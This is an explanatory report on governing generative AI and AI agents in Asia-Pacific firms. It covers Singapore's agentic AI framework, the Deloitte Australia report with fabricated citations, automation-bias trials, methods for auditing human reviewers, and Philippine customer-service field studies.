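# Governing generative AI in Asia-Pacific companies as it moves from giving advice to taking decisions

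## How generative AI moves from advising to acting

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) produces text, computer code, speech or images. Most of the systems used in business run on large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to write and answer in ordinary language. Companies across Asia-Pacific first used these systems as assistants. An employee asked for a draft, a summary or a score, read the result and decided what to do with it. This is called advisory use. Many companies now also run AI agents, which use a language model to plan a series of steps and software tools to carry them out. An agent may close a help-desk ticket, change a customer's record or prepare a payment. Governing agents means deciding what they may do without human approval and who is accountable when something goes wrong.

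### One refund, four arrangements

A customer of an invented online shop in Singapore writes that an S$80 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. Either a person or software has to read the message, find the order, check the returns policy, decide the amount, pay it and reply. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, has published guidance for companies that use agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework distinguishes four levels of human involvement, citing earlier work from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

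At the first level, which is still advisory use, the agent proposes and a human operates. The agent reads the complaint, recommends refunding S$80 and drafts a reply. A clerk checks the order, enters the refund and sends the message. IMDA says the person at this level reviews and approves every action, so on a strict reading the clerk would also approve each lookup the agent makes.

At the second, the agent and the human collaborate. The agent finds the order, checks the policy and fills in the refund form, then stops, because a payment is a significant step that needs the clerk's approval. This stop is a human checkpoint, a point where the process waits until a person approves. The clerk can also pause the agent or take over the case at any time.

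At the third level, the agent does the work and needs human approval only at critical steps or when something fails. One of IMDA's examples is a payment above a predefined amount. If the shop sets that amount at S$100, the agent issues the kettle refund without review, but a S$900 laptop refund waits for the clerk's approval.

At the fourth, the agent operates while a human observes. The agent issues the laptop refund too. A supervisor may later audit the week's refunds, find that the customer never returned the laptop, and try to get the money back.

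A manager would want to move along this scale because each level requires fewer human approvals. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 refund requests a week, each requiring six actions, and 950 of the requests are for less than S$100. The strict version of the first level requires 6,000 approvals, the second 1,000, the third about 50, and the fourth none. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

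The cost of letting the agent act is harder to see, because a S$100 limit caps each refund but not the total. If the agent misreads the returns policy and wrongly pays S$80 on all 950 small requests, the shop loses S$76,000 in a week without any of the refunds reaching the checkpoint. The shop could add a weekly cap, but only if someone anticipates the need for one.

The decision to pay a small refund passes from the clerk to the agent between the second and third levels. But the agent already makes smaller judgments at the second level, such as which records to open and whether a cracked lid counts as a fault under the policy. A clerk with 1,000 approvals to get through may never check these judgments.

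### What an agent can do and what it decides

Human involvement is only part of what makes one agent riskier than another. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the set of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach a goal, without a person's approval. It depends on the agent's instructions as well as on human involvement. An agent that must follow a written procedure line by line has less autonomy than one told to use its own judgment, even if nobody approves either agent's steps. According to IMDA, most company systems mix fixed rules with some autonomy.

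The two properties vary independently. IMDA shows this with a grid for a software engineering agent, and the same grid applies to the refund desk.

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | The agent sees a list of orders and needs a clerk's approval to open any of them. It cannot pay. | The agent can open records, pay refunds and email customers, but it follows a fixed procedure and a clerk approves each step. |
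| **More autonomy** | The agent searches orders, delivery records and past complaints however it likes to work out what went wrong. It cannot change a record or pay. | The agent investigates, sets the amount, pays it and emails the customer on its own. |

The investigating agent in the lower left has a lot of freedom but cannot pay out any money, however badly it reasons. The agent in the upper right is closely supervised, yet it could drain the refund budget if the clerk approves without reading. IMDA therefore treats the scope of an agent's actions as affecting how bad an error could be, and its autonomy as affecting how likely an error is.

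A company that watches only one of the two can therefore misjudge its position. How safe it is to have a human approve everything depends on what the human is approving. Action-space can also grow all at once. IMDA describes computer use agents, whose main tool is a computer with a browser and which can scroll, click and type wherever a person could. With such a tool, the refund agent could reach anything the clerk's login gives access to, even though nobody at the shop had listed those actions one by one.

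### The standing of the Singapore framework

Much of the regional discussion of agents uses vocabulary from IMDA's framework, which is voluntary. Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's statement, presents it as guidance for organisations that build agents in-house or buy them from others, and as an extension of a more general AI framework that Singapore introduced in 2020.

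The advice falls under four headings: assess and limit the risks before deployment, make humans meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and equip users to do their part. IMDA calls the text a living document and revised it quickly after feedback from more than 60 companies, releasing version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 and a further update on 5 June. *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, highlights the new material on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

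The revision also added case studies that companies submitted at IMDA's invitation. They describe the companies' own practice, and most include no independent measurement of results. They show how firms say they have set up their agents, but are weak evidence that the set-ups work.

### Who answers for the refund

Suppose the agent wrongly refuses to refund the kettle. The customer will want to know who is responsible, but "responsible" can mean several things.

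Accountability is the duty of a named person or organisation to explain a decision and bear its consequences. At the shop, this duty might fall to the head of customer service. Day-to-day responsibility covers tasks, which a company can divide finely and partly pass to suppliers. For example, an engineer sets the S$100 limit, a clerk works through the approvals, and a security team controls the agent's credentials. Legal liability covers what a court or regulator can enforce, including whether the customer can make the shop pay and whether the shop can recover the money from its software supplier, which voluntary guidance cannot settle.

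IMDA says the deployer (the organisation that uses an AI system, as distinct from the one that built it) and the people who oversee the agent remain accountable for what the agent does. The deployer can divide tasks among teams, with leaders defining the permitted uses, product teams building, testing and monitoring the agent, security staff setting baseline protections, and users following the rules and reporting faults. When companies use outside suppliers, IMDA advises them to set out each party's obligations in the contract and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain.

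PwC Singapore, the professional services firm, supplied an example in which three agents draft sections of internal reports. A single "use case owner" remains accountable for the application's responsible use and for ensuring human oversight. Technology risk staff advise on controls, an internal unit called the AI Factory builds and monitors the system, and subject specialists check and approve each draft before anyone relies on it. This case is easy in one respect, because the agents only write drafts. In a refund system at the third or fourth level, no specialist would approve the output in most cases, and the owner would have to account for decisions that no colleague had seen.

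Few large companies in Japan seem to have written any of this down. In July 2026, the software vendor Cybozu surveyed 551 organisations there with at least 1,000 employees, excluding those in information and communications. According to Mynavi News' report on the results, *大企業の6割がAIエージェント導入に着手、責任の所在を明文化している企業は16％* (2026), 16% had put in writing who is responsible for an agent's decisions and actions, and 20% had arrangements for reviewing the log of what an agent did. The second figure is more worrying for anyone running agents at the fourth level, where reviewing the log afterwards may be the only human check left.

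AI projects are also often led by people who are not close to the business decision. Japan's Innovation Platform Agency (IPA), a government-affiliated body, received responses from 1,799 firms for its *DX Trend 2026* (2026). Among those using, testing or considering AI, 46.0% named the head of the IT department as a leader of the effort, and 2.9% named a chief AI officer. An IT head can be capable of running the refund agent without being the right person to explain why the shop turned a customer down.

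### Why companies miss the change

The move from advice to action can happen without anyone deciding on it. *APAC's Quiet AI Reckoning* (Menon, 2025), an article on the technology site TechRepublic, partly attributes this to vendors, who keep adding functions to products that customers already have. Each addition is small enough to escape notice, so a tool bought to draft text later gains the ability to recommend actions or coordinate tasks.

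At the refund desk, the shop might buy help-desk software to draft replies. An update then puts a suggested refund amount beside each draft, and another adds a button that applies the refund. Later, a setting appears that applies small refunds automatically, and a team leader switches it on during a busy December. The shop has now gone from the first level to the third without anyone there buying an agent or assessing the risks of one.

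There is some survey evidence for this route. In Cybozu's sample, 59% were using or considering agent functions inside online software they already had, the most common way of obtaining agents. In Singapore, almost nine in ten enterprises that use AI rely on off-the-shelf commercial tools such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, according to IMDA figures in CNA's *Singapore's digital economy grows to S$144.1 billion as AI adoption accelerates*. These figures show that the conditions for missing a change are common, but not that companies have missed one.

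Menon's other explanation is that AI systems now produce work that looks finished at an earlier stage, so fewer people review it, and a decision can be half made before anyone consciously takes it. A clerk who would fill in the gaps in a rough refund note is likely to simply approve a polished one that already has the order number, the policy clause and a courteous reply. Menon, an editor who covers business technology in the region, offers this as an observation and gives no measurements. She does describe a trial at a previous employer in which an AI system was to send the first email to old sales leads, with a person stepping in only if somebody replied. This meant that nobody was responsible for stopping a bad first email. Her team worked with the vendor to override the system's built-in personality and retrain it before letting it send emails to real leads.

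### How many companies use agents

Estimates of agent use vary enormously depending on who conducts the survey. Singapore's most careful official survey does not cover agents, but it is a useful check on surveys that do. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Among Firms* (Soon, 2026) reports on 2,560 private establishments that the Ministry of Manpower surveyed between January and March 2026. It puts AI adoption at 28.5% of firms, but this includes the 7.4% that were only planning to adopt it. Just 3.8% of all firms had integrated AI into their core processes.

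According to IMDA figures reported by CNA in October 2026, 23.5% of Singapore enterprises used AI in 2025, up from 14.7% a year earlier. Of those users, 28.3% customised their tools, for example by building agents. This means about 7% of all enterprises customised AI tools, and only some of those built agents. The 7% does not include firms that only used agents supplied ready-made in other software.

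Vendor surveys report higher adoption than the official figures do. ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office work, polled 200 leaders in Singapore and found that 51% of organisations had deployed agentic AI, up from 22% in 2025, according to HRD's *Agentic AI adoption in Singapore more than doubles in 2026* (2026). Cybozu's figure for large Japanese organisations is 62%, made up of 16% using agents company-wide, 30% using them in limited areas and 16% still in trials. Company size probably explains some of the gap with the official figures, since the Ministry of Manpower survey found that adoption of AI in general ranged from 23.9% among firms with fewer than 25 employees to 76.4% among those with more than 500. A loose definition of "deployed" may explain more of it. For the typical company in Singapore, the official figures are the better guide.

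*企業等におけるAI利用の進展* (2026), a chapter of the Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' 2026 communications white paper, includes a company survey on generative AI. Among Japanese respondents, 9.9% had redesigned their customer support process around the technology, another 22.1% used it for particular tasks within a department, and 29.4% had not introduced it in customer support. The chapter also reports that 15.3% of Japanese respondents said their staff had the technical means to build generative AI applications or agents, compared with 31.1% of Chinese respondents.

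Almost none of these surveys record the level of human involvement. A 2025 survey by the market research firm IDC is a partial exception. Yeo, in *Governing the Machine*, draws on it to report that 33% of Asia-Pacific financial institutions already used generative AI to deal directly with customers with no human in the loop. He doesn't give the number of institutions or name a sponsor for the survey. The figure also doesn't separate advising from acting, so it would include both a bank chatbot that explains card fees unsupervised and one that reverses them.

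## Human sign-off on AI drafts: Deloitte Australia and Bank of Singapore

When AI is used for advice, the person who reads its draft is usually the last safeguard before somebody relies on it. Companies that let AI write reports or client files therefore tend to promise that a professional will check the text. How well this safeguard works depends on what the professional checks. In one Australian case, internal government papers show which details people checked before publication and which they didn't.

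### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that penalises job seekers who do not meet the conditions of their benefits. Deloitte had to establish whether the framework's IT worked as intended. The fee was A$440,000, according to Newsday (2025). Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025, and the department published it that month.

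Chris Rudge, an outside reader who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited work his colleagues had never written. According to Accounting Times, he found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to them. Fortune (2025) reports that he alerted the media, and on 22 August a journalist sent a list of errors to the department.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released its correspondence under freedom of information law. The journalist's list included two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that neither existed, and a law journal article by Carolyn Adams that nobody could find. The same afternoon, Deloitte drafted a reply to the media in which it stood by its work, maintained that the content of each cited article was accurate, and conceded only that a few titles did not fully match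 their sources. The department declined to approve the reply.

Five days later the journalist pointed out a more serious error. The report quoted a judge at paragraphs 25 and 26 of *Amato v Commonwealth*, a 2019 Federal Court case about an automated welfare debt. The court's orders had no paragraph 25 or 26 and did not contain the quote. The case number in the report belonged to an unrelated migration dispute.

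On 2 September, Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and complete and format citations, and that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed to the use of AI for a different task, analysing computer code. In a letter dated 8 September, its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, objected that Deloitte had never told her department that AI was the cause. She noted that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and she asked it to refund the final instalment of its fee.

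Deloitte sent a corrected version on 26 September, after a review under its Chief Risk Officer, and said the report's findings and recommendations had not changed. The department put the new version online on a Friday before a long weekend. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, counted more than a dozen deletions of nonexistent references and footnotes. In its covering letter, Deloitte also said it had updated the methodology to record the code-analysis tool that the department had agreed to. It listed no similar note about the use of AI for the citations.

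### Which check would have caught which error

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations checked the footnotes before publication. On 1 July, an official there sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting faults, nine of them broken web links. One of these links was in footnote 47. Footnote 48 cited one of the nonexistent books attributed to Crawford, but it had no link, so it was not on the list.

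The errors in the report needed other kinds of checking:

| Error in the report | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|
| A book or article that does not exist | Look for it in a library catalogue or the journal's contents page |
| A quote the judge never wrote | Open the court's orders and find the paragraph |
| A real case under the wrong number | Search for the number in a court database |
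| A real article that may not support the point | Read the article beside the sentence that relies on it |

The first three checks take minutes each and require little expertise. The consultant who ran the AI tool, a quality reviewer at Deloitte or an official at the department could have done them. The consultant was in the best position to do so, because the others may not have known that AI had completed the references. The missing disclosure mattered because an official who knew about the AI use would have had a reason to look up the sources, not just test the links, in the day and a half that the department's timetable left for comments.

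The fourth check is harder, and its result can be disputed. The report cited the welfare scholar Terry Carney in support of a modular design for the IT system. The journalist objected that Carney's article argues against excessive conditions on welfare, and Deloitte called the apparent conflict largely academic. Only someone who knew the subject could have judged whether the article supported the report's point, even if every entry in the reference list had been correct.

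Even a deliberate search for errors can miss some. The department's papers include a footnote-by-footnote check of the published report. The report has 141 footnotes, and the checker flagged more than 40 entries in them, many for small faults such as a wrong date. Five footnotes cited the same ombudsman's report under the wrong number, but the checker flagged only three and marked the other two as accurate.

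### The refund and the new contract terms

Deloitte refunded A$97,587, the final instalment and less than a quarter of the fee. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) describes the Senate hearing where the figure came out and where Finance said it had learned of the errors from the media. Two months later, Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved government suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

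The government's November 2025 AI plan for the public service also now requires firms on two large supplier panels to declare any planned use of AI when they respond to a request for a quote. The Oberon Review reports that new model clauses also make contractors fully responsible for their work, whether or not they used generative AI. The Australian Government's *Appendix A* to the plan set a deadline of the end of 2025 for the two panels. Deloitte did its review under one of these panels, so a similar job today should fall under the new terms.

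The Department of Finance has turned the policy into contract templates. An agency can now forbid AI or consent to it. If it consents, the supplier may use only the systems the agency approved, must check the quality of their output, and must keep detailed records of their use. The declaration and the records address what went wrong in Deloitte's case, since a client could use them to see which parts of a report to distrust. The duty to check quality is weaker because the clause, as Finance summarises it, doesn't specify how thorough a check must be. A supplier could argue that testing every link is enough to comply.

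### How people review flawed AI output

The released papers do not show whether someone at Deloitte read the invented references and believed them, or whether nobody looked at them. If nobody looked, a rule that somebody must check the references would deal with the problem. The rule would do much less if someone read and believed them, which would be a case of automation bias.

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong the bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly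 when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

Unlike that experiment, more recent ones involve language models. The clearest so far come from medicine, where researchers can score a decision against a known answer.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 participating physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half saw the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Physicians who didn't know which group each participant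 was in scored the answers.

The group with sound advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician. The flawed-advice group's average includes three cases with sound advice, so the drop in score on the flawed cases was probably larger, about 28 points if it occurred only on those cases.

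But this trial had no group working without AI, so it is unclear how many of the mistakes participants would have made anyway. On the three altered cases, one group received correct advice and the other received wrong advice. Part of the gap between them may therefore come from lacking correct advice rather than from trusting wrong advice. The result does show that trained people did not fully compensate for the AI's errors.

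Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, got closer to this by first asking physicians for their own answers. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 dermatology questions. They then saw an AI system's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

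The 23 reversals are more relevant to sign-off. In 48 decisions, the physician started out right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they judged that none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. These are small numbers, and the researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random, so the errors that came with a convincing source may have been harder to spot in any case. Chanda and colleagues also point out that the physicians did not defer blindly, since they resisted wrong advice in almost two-thirds of these decisions.

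Still, this finding is a concern for any firm that relies on citations to guard against AI errors. The physicians had the sources in front of them, and they often dropped a correct answer because a source looked right. Readers of Deloitte's report had a similar reason to feel reassured when they saw an author, a publisher and page numbers, even though some of the cited books did not exist.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training each assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings came from three language models of different families. This group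 scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

A company could copy this fairly cheaply by having other models rate each draft before a person sees it. The true benefit might be small, because the interval comes close to zero, and the trial does not separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. A green light on a flawed draft could also make the reviewer less careful, especially if the models tend to miss the same flaws.

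All of these participants were clinicians working on test cases, many of which contained errors. An office reviewer may see one seriously flawed draft in a hundred, knows the clients, and can ask a colleague, so I would not apply the percentages to a bank. But the finding that neither expertise nor a short course made people reliable at catching an AI's errors still seems to apply.

### Source-of-wealth memos at Bank of Singapore

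Before a private bank accepts a client, it must establish where the client's money came from. At Bank of Singapore, the private banking arm of OCBC, relationship managers used to read hundreds of pages of tax notices, company filings, payslips and property valuations and write a memo. In June 2025, according to OCBC's *Private Banking*, the bank launched an AI system that writes the first draft of that memo.

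The manager gathers and uploads the documents. Agents with narrow tasks extract the information, draft the memo and check it, and the system compares the client's account with benchmarks such as typical salaries and company revenues. The AI has no authority to accept the client. According to IMDA's case study, people review its work at critical points, including after it has assessed the income and financial documents. The manager then corrects and refines the draft, and internal review teams assess it as part of the bank's anti-money-laundering controls.

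This arrangement has advantages over the way Deloitte handled its citations. Everyone involved knows that AI wrote the draft. Most of its claims should trace back to a document in the file, so a reviewer can compare the two. The draft also gets a second review from people other than the relationship manager, who has a commercial interest in opening the account.

The weak point is that the manager no longer sifts through the documents. Bank of Singapore (2025) quotes one who used to spend days doing this and now verifies the uploaded details and refines the text. Suppose a client attributes S$20 million to the sale of a company, and the draft correctly cites the sale agreement. A loan document elsewhere in the file shows that the buyer borrowed half of the price from the client and never repaid it. If the draft leaves out the loan, the memo will mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate.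 A manager who had read the whole file to write the memo would have had a good chance of noticing the omission, but one who only checks each sentence against its source would be unlikely to notice it.

The bank reports that preparation time fell from ten days to one hour and that accuracy improved substantially, but it gives no error rates for the old or new memos to support the claim about accuracy.

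The bank's descriptions also differ on how independently the agents act. In IMDA's case study, they operate only when a predefined workflow triggers them. In OCBC's *Driving customer centricity through AI, Digital and Data*, the agent "independently initiates and coordinates tasks", including prompts for missing information. Both can be true if the workflow starts the agent and the agent then chooses some of its steps. But an agent that decides which missing information to request also influences what evidence the reviewer will see. OCBC adds that the agent refines its behaviour from past inputs, so a test of the reviewers and the system together would need repeating.

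The bank has since started using AI at an earlier stage. OCBC (2026) describes HELIOS, a platform that completes much of the background research before a manager first approaches a prospective client. The bank aims to open accounts in 15 business days, compared with an industry median of about six weeks. It says managers and internal review teams remain ultimately accountable for reviews and decisions. Compliance staff will now also use the platform to suggest promising clients to managers. This gives them a stake in the success of people they may later have to reject, so the independence of the second review deserves more scrutiny than before.

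### Who checks that the checking works

PwC Singapore divides responsibility for AI-drafted reports among a separate owner, risk advisers, builders and reviewers, which covers several of the gaps in the Deloitte case. Subject specialists must check a draft for accuracy, completeness and fit with the firm's methods. The builders connect the system to approved sources and maintain the prompts. They also handle changes to the underlying model, so a specialist does not have to work out why the drafts suddenly read differently. If an invented reference got through, PwC could ask the specialist why nobody looked it up and the builders why the system produced it.

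These duties apply to an application that the firm knows about. They would offer less protection if a consultant pasted a bibliography into another AI tool without telling the firm. To guard against that, a firm needs a rule on declaring AI use and a reviewer who checks references regardless of their source.

Separate roles also don't show whether the specialists catch errors well, and a signature on every draft is poor evidence that they do. IMDA suggests that companies audit their reviewers by tracking the override rate (the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or change) and review time. A low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and a short review time may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue.

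### Why a low override rate is hard to read

Suppose two teams each review 1,000 AI drafts, and overrule a draft only when they find a serious flaw.

| | Careful team | Careless team |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flawed drafts | 10 | 50 |
| Share of flawed drafts caught | 80% | 16% |
| Drafts overruled | 8 | 8 |
| Override rate | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Flawed drafts approved | 2 | 42 |

A manager who sees only the override rate can't tell the teams apart, although one has approved 21 times as many flawed drafts as the other. The number of overrides is the number of flawed drafts multiplied by the share that reviewers catch, and the company knows only the product, 8. A fall in the rate could likewise mean either that the AI has improved or that the reviewers have stopped reading.

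The override rate can also be misleadingly high. Managers at Bank of Singapore routinely refine the drafts, so if every edit counts as an override, the rate could approach 100% even if they only ever improve the wording. A company would have to record substantive corrections separately to learn anything about errors from the rate.

Review time has similar problems. One reviewer may spend 20 minutes polishing a memo without opening any sources, while another reads the three documents that matter and finishes in ten. Very short times are still informative, because nobody can check a complex client file in 20 seconds. There is little evidence about less extreme times. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which pathologists used an AI system that was not a language model, found automation bias in about 7% of cases, and time pressure did not make it more frequent. With so few such cases,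 the experiment could easily have missed an effect. Its results also suggest that the errors became more severe under time pressure.

### Planting known errors

The trials in Pakistan could measure how well people dealt with bad advice because the researchers knew where the errors were. A company can test its reviewers the same way by slipping drafts with known errors into the normal review queue.

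Suppose the company plants 50 flawed drafts among each team's 1,000. If the teams perform as before, the careful one catches 40 of them and the careless one 8. The company can use these catch rates, 80% and 16%, to estimate how many other flawed drafts each team received. The careful team caught 8, which implies a total of 10 (8 ÷ 80%), so 2 got through. The careless team also caught 8, which implies a total of 50 (8 ÷ 16%), so 42 got through.

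These estimates are rough. With 50 planted drafts, the 95% confidence interval for the share caught is about 67% to 89% for the careful team and about 8% to 29% for the careless one. These intervals are far enough apart to distinguish the teams, but the careless team could have approved anywhere from about 20 to 88 flawed drafts, even before allowing for chance in the 8 real catches. With only ten planted drafts, the intervals for a team that caught eight and a team that caught two would overlap slightly.

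The method also assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. A misspelt client name would make reviewers look better than they are, whereas a missing loan document would be a serious test. Planting several kinds of error and reporting the results separately would reveal weaknesses that an average would hide, such as a team catching every wrong figure but no omissions. Planting errors also makes flawed drafts more common than usual, and reviewers who know about the tests may read more carefully while the tests last. Spreading the planted drafts over a year would reduce both effects.

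The test mostly takes staff time. If a specialist needs an hour to write a convincing flawed draft and a reviewer needs half an hour to read it, 50 planted drafts take 75 hours. Reviewing the 1,000 real drafts takes 500 hours, so the test adds 15%. The company can reuse some drafts with other teams, though reviewers will eventually recognise them. A planted draft could also be used by mistake, and a false statement about a client's wealth would be a serious error in a bank's files. Somebody outside the review team therefore has to keep a list of the planted drafts and withdraw each one as soon as the reviewer has decided.

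A company that finds this too risky can have a second person thoroughly recheck a random sample of approved drafts. In 100 drafts from each team, this person would expect to find about four flawed ones from the careless team and most likely none from the careful one. The errors would be real, so the company wouldn't have to invent realistic ones. But at two hours per draft, rechecking would take 200 hours for each team, and it relies on the second person noticing what the first one missed.

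## AI suggestions and AI job interviews in Philippine service firms

The experiments with doctors tested judgment on prepared cases, while two field studies followed people through months of real work. Most or all of that work was in the Philippines, where customer service employs an estimated 1.5 million people or more. In the first study, AI suggested replies and an employee decided what to send. In the second, AI conducted job interviews and a recruiter used the information it collected to decide whom to hire.

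### Suggested replies in customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support staff who answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. The staff worked for a large software company, directly or through outsourcing firms, and about 80% were in the Philippines. The AI tool ran on GPT-3, a language model several generations behind today's. Its supplier had trained it further on past chats and given extra weight to those of the best performers. During a chat, the tool suggested replies and provided links to technical documents. The employee could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

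The company introduced the tool in stages, mostly between autumn 2020 and the following winter. Each user first needed three hours of online training, which only two people taught. Managers also put teammates in different training sessions to avoid disrupting service. On average, 5% of a team had access in October 2020 and 70% in January 2021. The researchers could therefore compare how a person's work changed after they got the tool with how it changed over the same months for colleagues who didn't have it.

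This is weaker evidence than random assignment would give, because managers chose who got the tool first. Staff who eventually got it were resolving 2.0 problems an hour beforehand, compared with 1.7 for those who never did. The researchers therefore compared each person with their own earlier record and adjusted for time in the job. A randomised pilot with about 50 staff pointed to a similar effect, but the researchers didn't know who had been in its control group, so they compared the pilot staff with everyone else who didn't have the tool.

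On average, the tool raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15%. Less skilled and less experienced staff gained about 30%, and the least skilled fifth gained 36%. With the tool, people two months into the job did as well as people with more than six months' experience who lacked it. Staff with over a year's experience resolved no more problems per hour than before, and the quality of their work fell slightly. (The first draft of the paper, from April 2023, gave an average gain of 14% and a gain of 34% for novices.)

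A likely reason is that the tool spread the habits of the best staff, who had little to learn from their own methods. It may have made their work worse by offering an adequate reply before they had thought of a better one. Staff followed 38% of suggestions on average, and this share rose over time. It rose as quickly among everyone else as among the most skilled, whose chats became slightly worse with the suggestions.

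This could be automation bias, but employees may also have been saving time. Someone with several customers waiting may reasonably send a reply that is a little worse than their own. The researchers counted a suggestion as followed if the employee copied it or typed something very similar, and this measure doesn't show how carefully the employee read it.

Top performers at other companies may have the same problem. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found that AI assistance disrupted the work of the best staff. There, the AI improved customer interactions but not how well customers' problems were resolved.

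### When the tool stopped working

The tool sometimes failed for a few minutes or hours. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that during these outages staff finished chats roughly 15% to 25% faster than before they had the tool, which suggests they had learned from it rather than only copying its suggestions. The improvement was small for people who had used the tool for a month and larger after three months. It appeared only among those who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, not among those who usually ignored them.

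This is encouraging for companies that worry about staff losing their skills, but the evidence is limited. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and customers who wrote in during an outage may have had different problems from usual. The researchers could measure only how long these chats took, and a shorter chat is not an improvement if the customer has to come back the next day. They also compared each person's work with what that person did before the tool arrived, so the results provide little evidence about people who have never done the job without it.

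A longer-term risk is that the tool will have fewer new solutions to learn from, because later versions are also trained on the best performers' chats and these people may increasingly send its suggestions. The researchers saw no decline in the tool's quality, but their study covered only the tool's early months.

### An experiment with 67,000 job applications

In the support study, the employee could still read everything the customer wrote, but an AI interviewer determines much of what the recruiter learns about the applicant.

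Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested an AI interviewer at PSG Global Solutions, which recruits entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. PSG received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible for the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 eligible applicants to the AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the other 13,396 choose.

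The AI interviewer, called Anna AI, spoke to applicants by phone. It told them at the start that it was an AI and that a human would make the hiring decision. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. Afterwards, a recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test results, scored the interview from 1 to 3, and decided whether to make an offer.

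| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more job offers, ten more people starting work and eight more still in the job a month later. In a survey, 61% of PSG's recruiters had predicted that AI interviews would be of lower quality, and only 13% had predicted better retention.

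Of the people who started work, 82% stayed for at least a month in both groups. The AI interviews therefore led to more hires, but those who started work were no more likely to stay that long. This is still a good result for PSG, because if recruiters had lowered their standards, the additional hires should have been more likely to drop out, and there is no sign that they were.

But one month is a short test, even in an industry where well over half the staff may leave each year. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to PSG after the experiment. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and PSG had no role in the analysis.

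### What applicants preferred

Among applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI. Convenience probably explains much of this, since they could do the AI interview straight away. The way PSG offered the choice may also have helped. If an applicant didn't respond in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted.

Applicants in the two assigned groups were about equally willing to recommend PSG to a friend. Those interviewed by the AI found the conversation less natural, but fewer reported feeling discriminated against because of their gender (3.3% versus 6.0%). Only 14% of those invited completed the survey. The transcripts show problems that a satisfaction score could miss. Applicants refused to continue talking to an AI in 5% of AI interviews, and the system failed in 7%.

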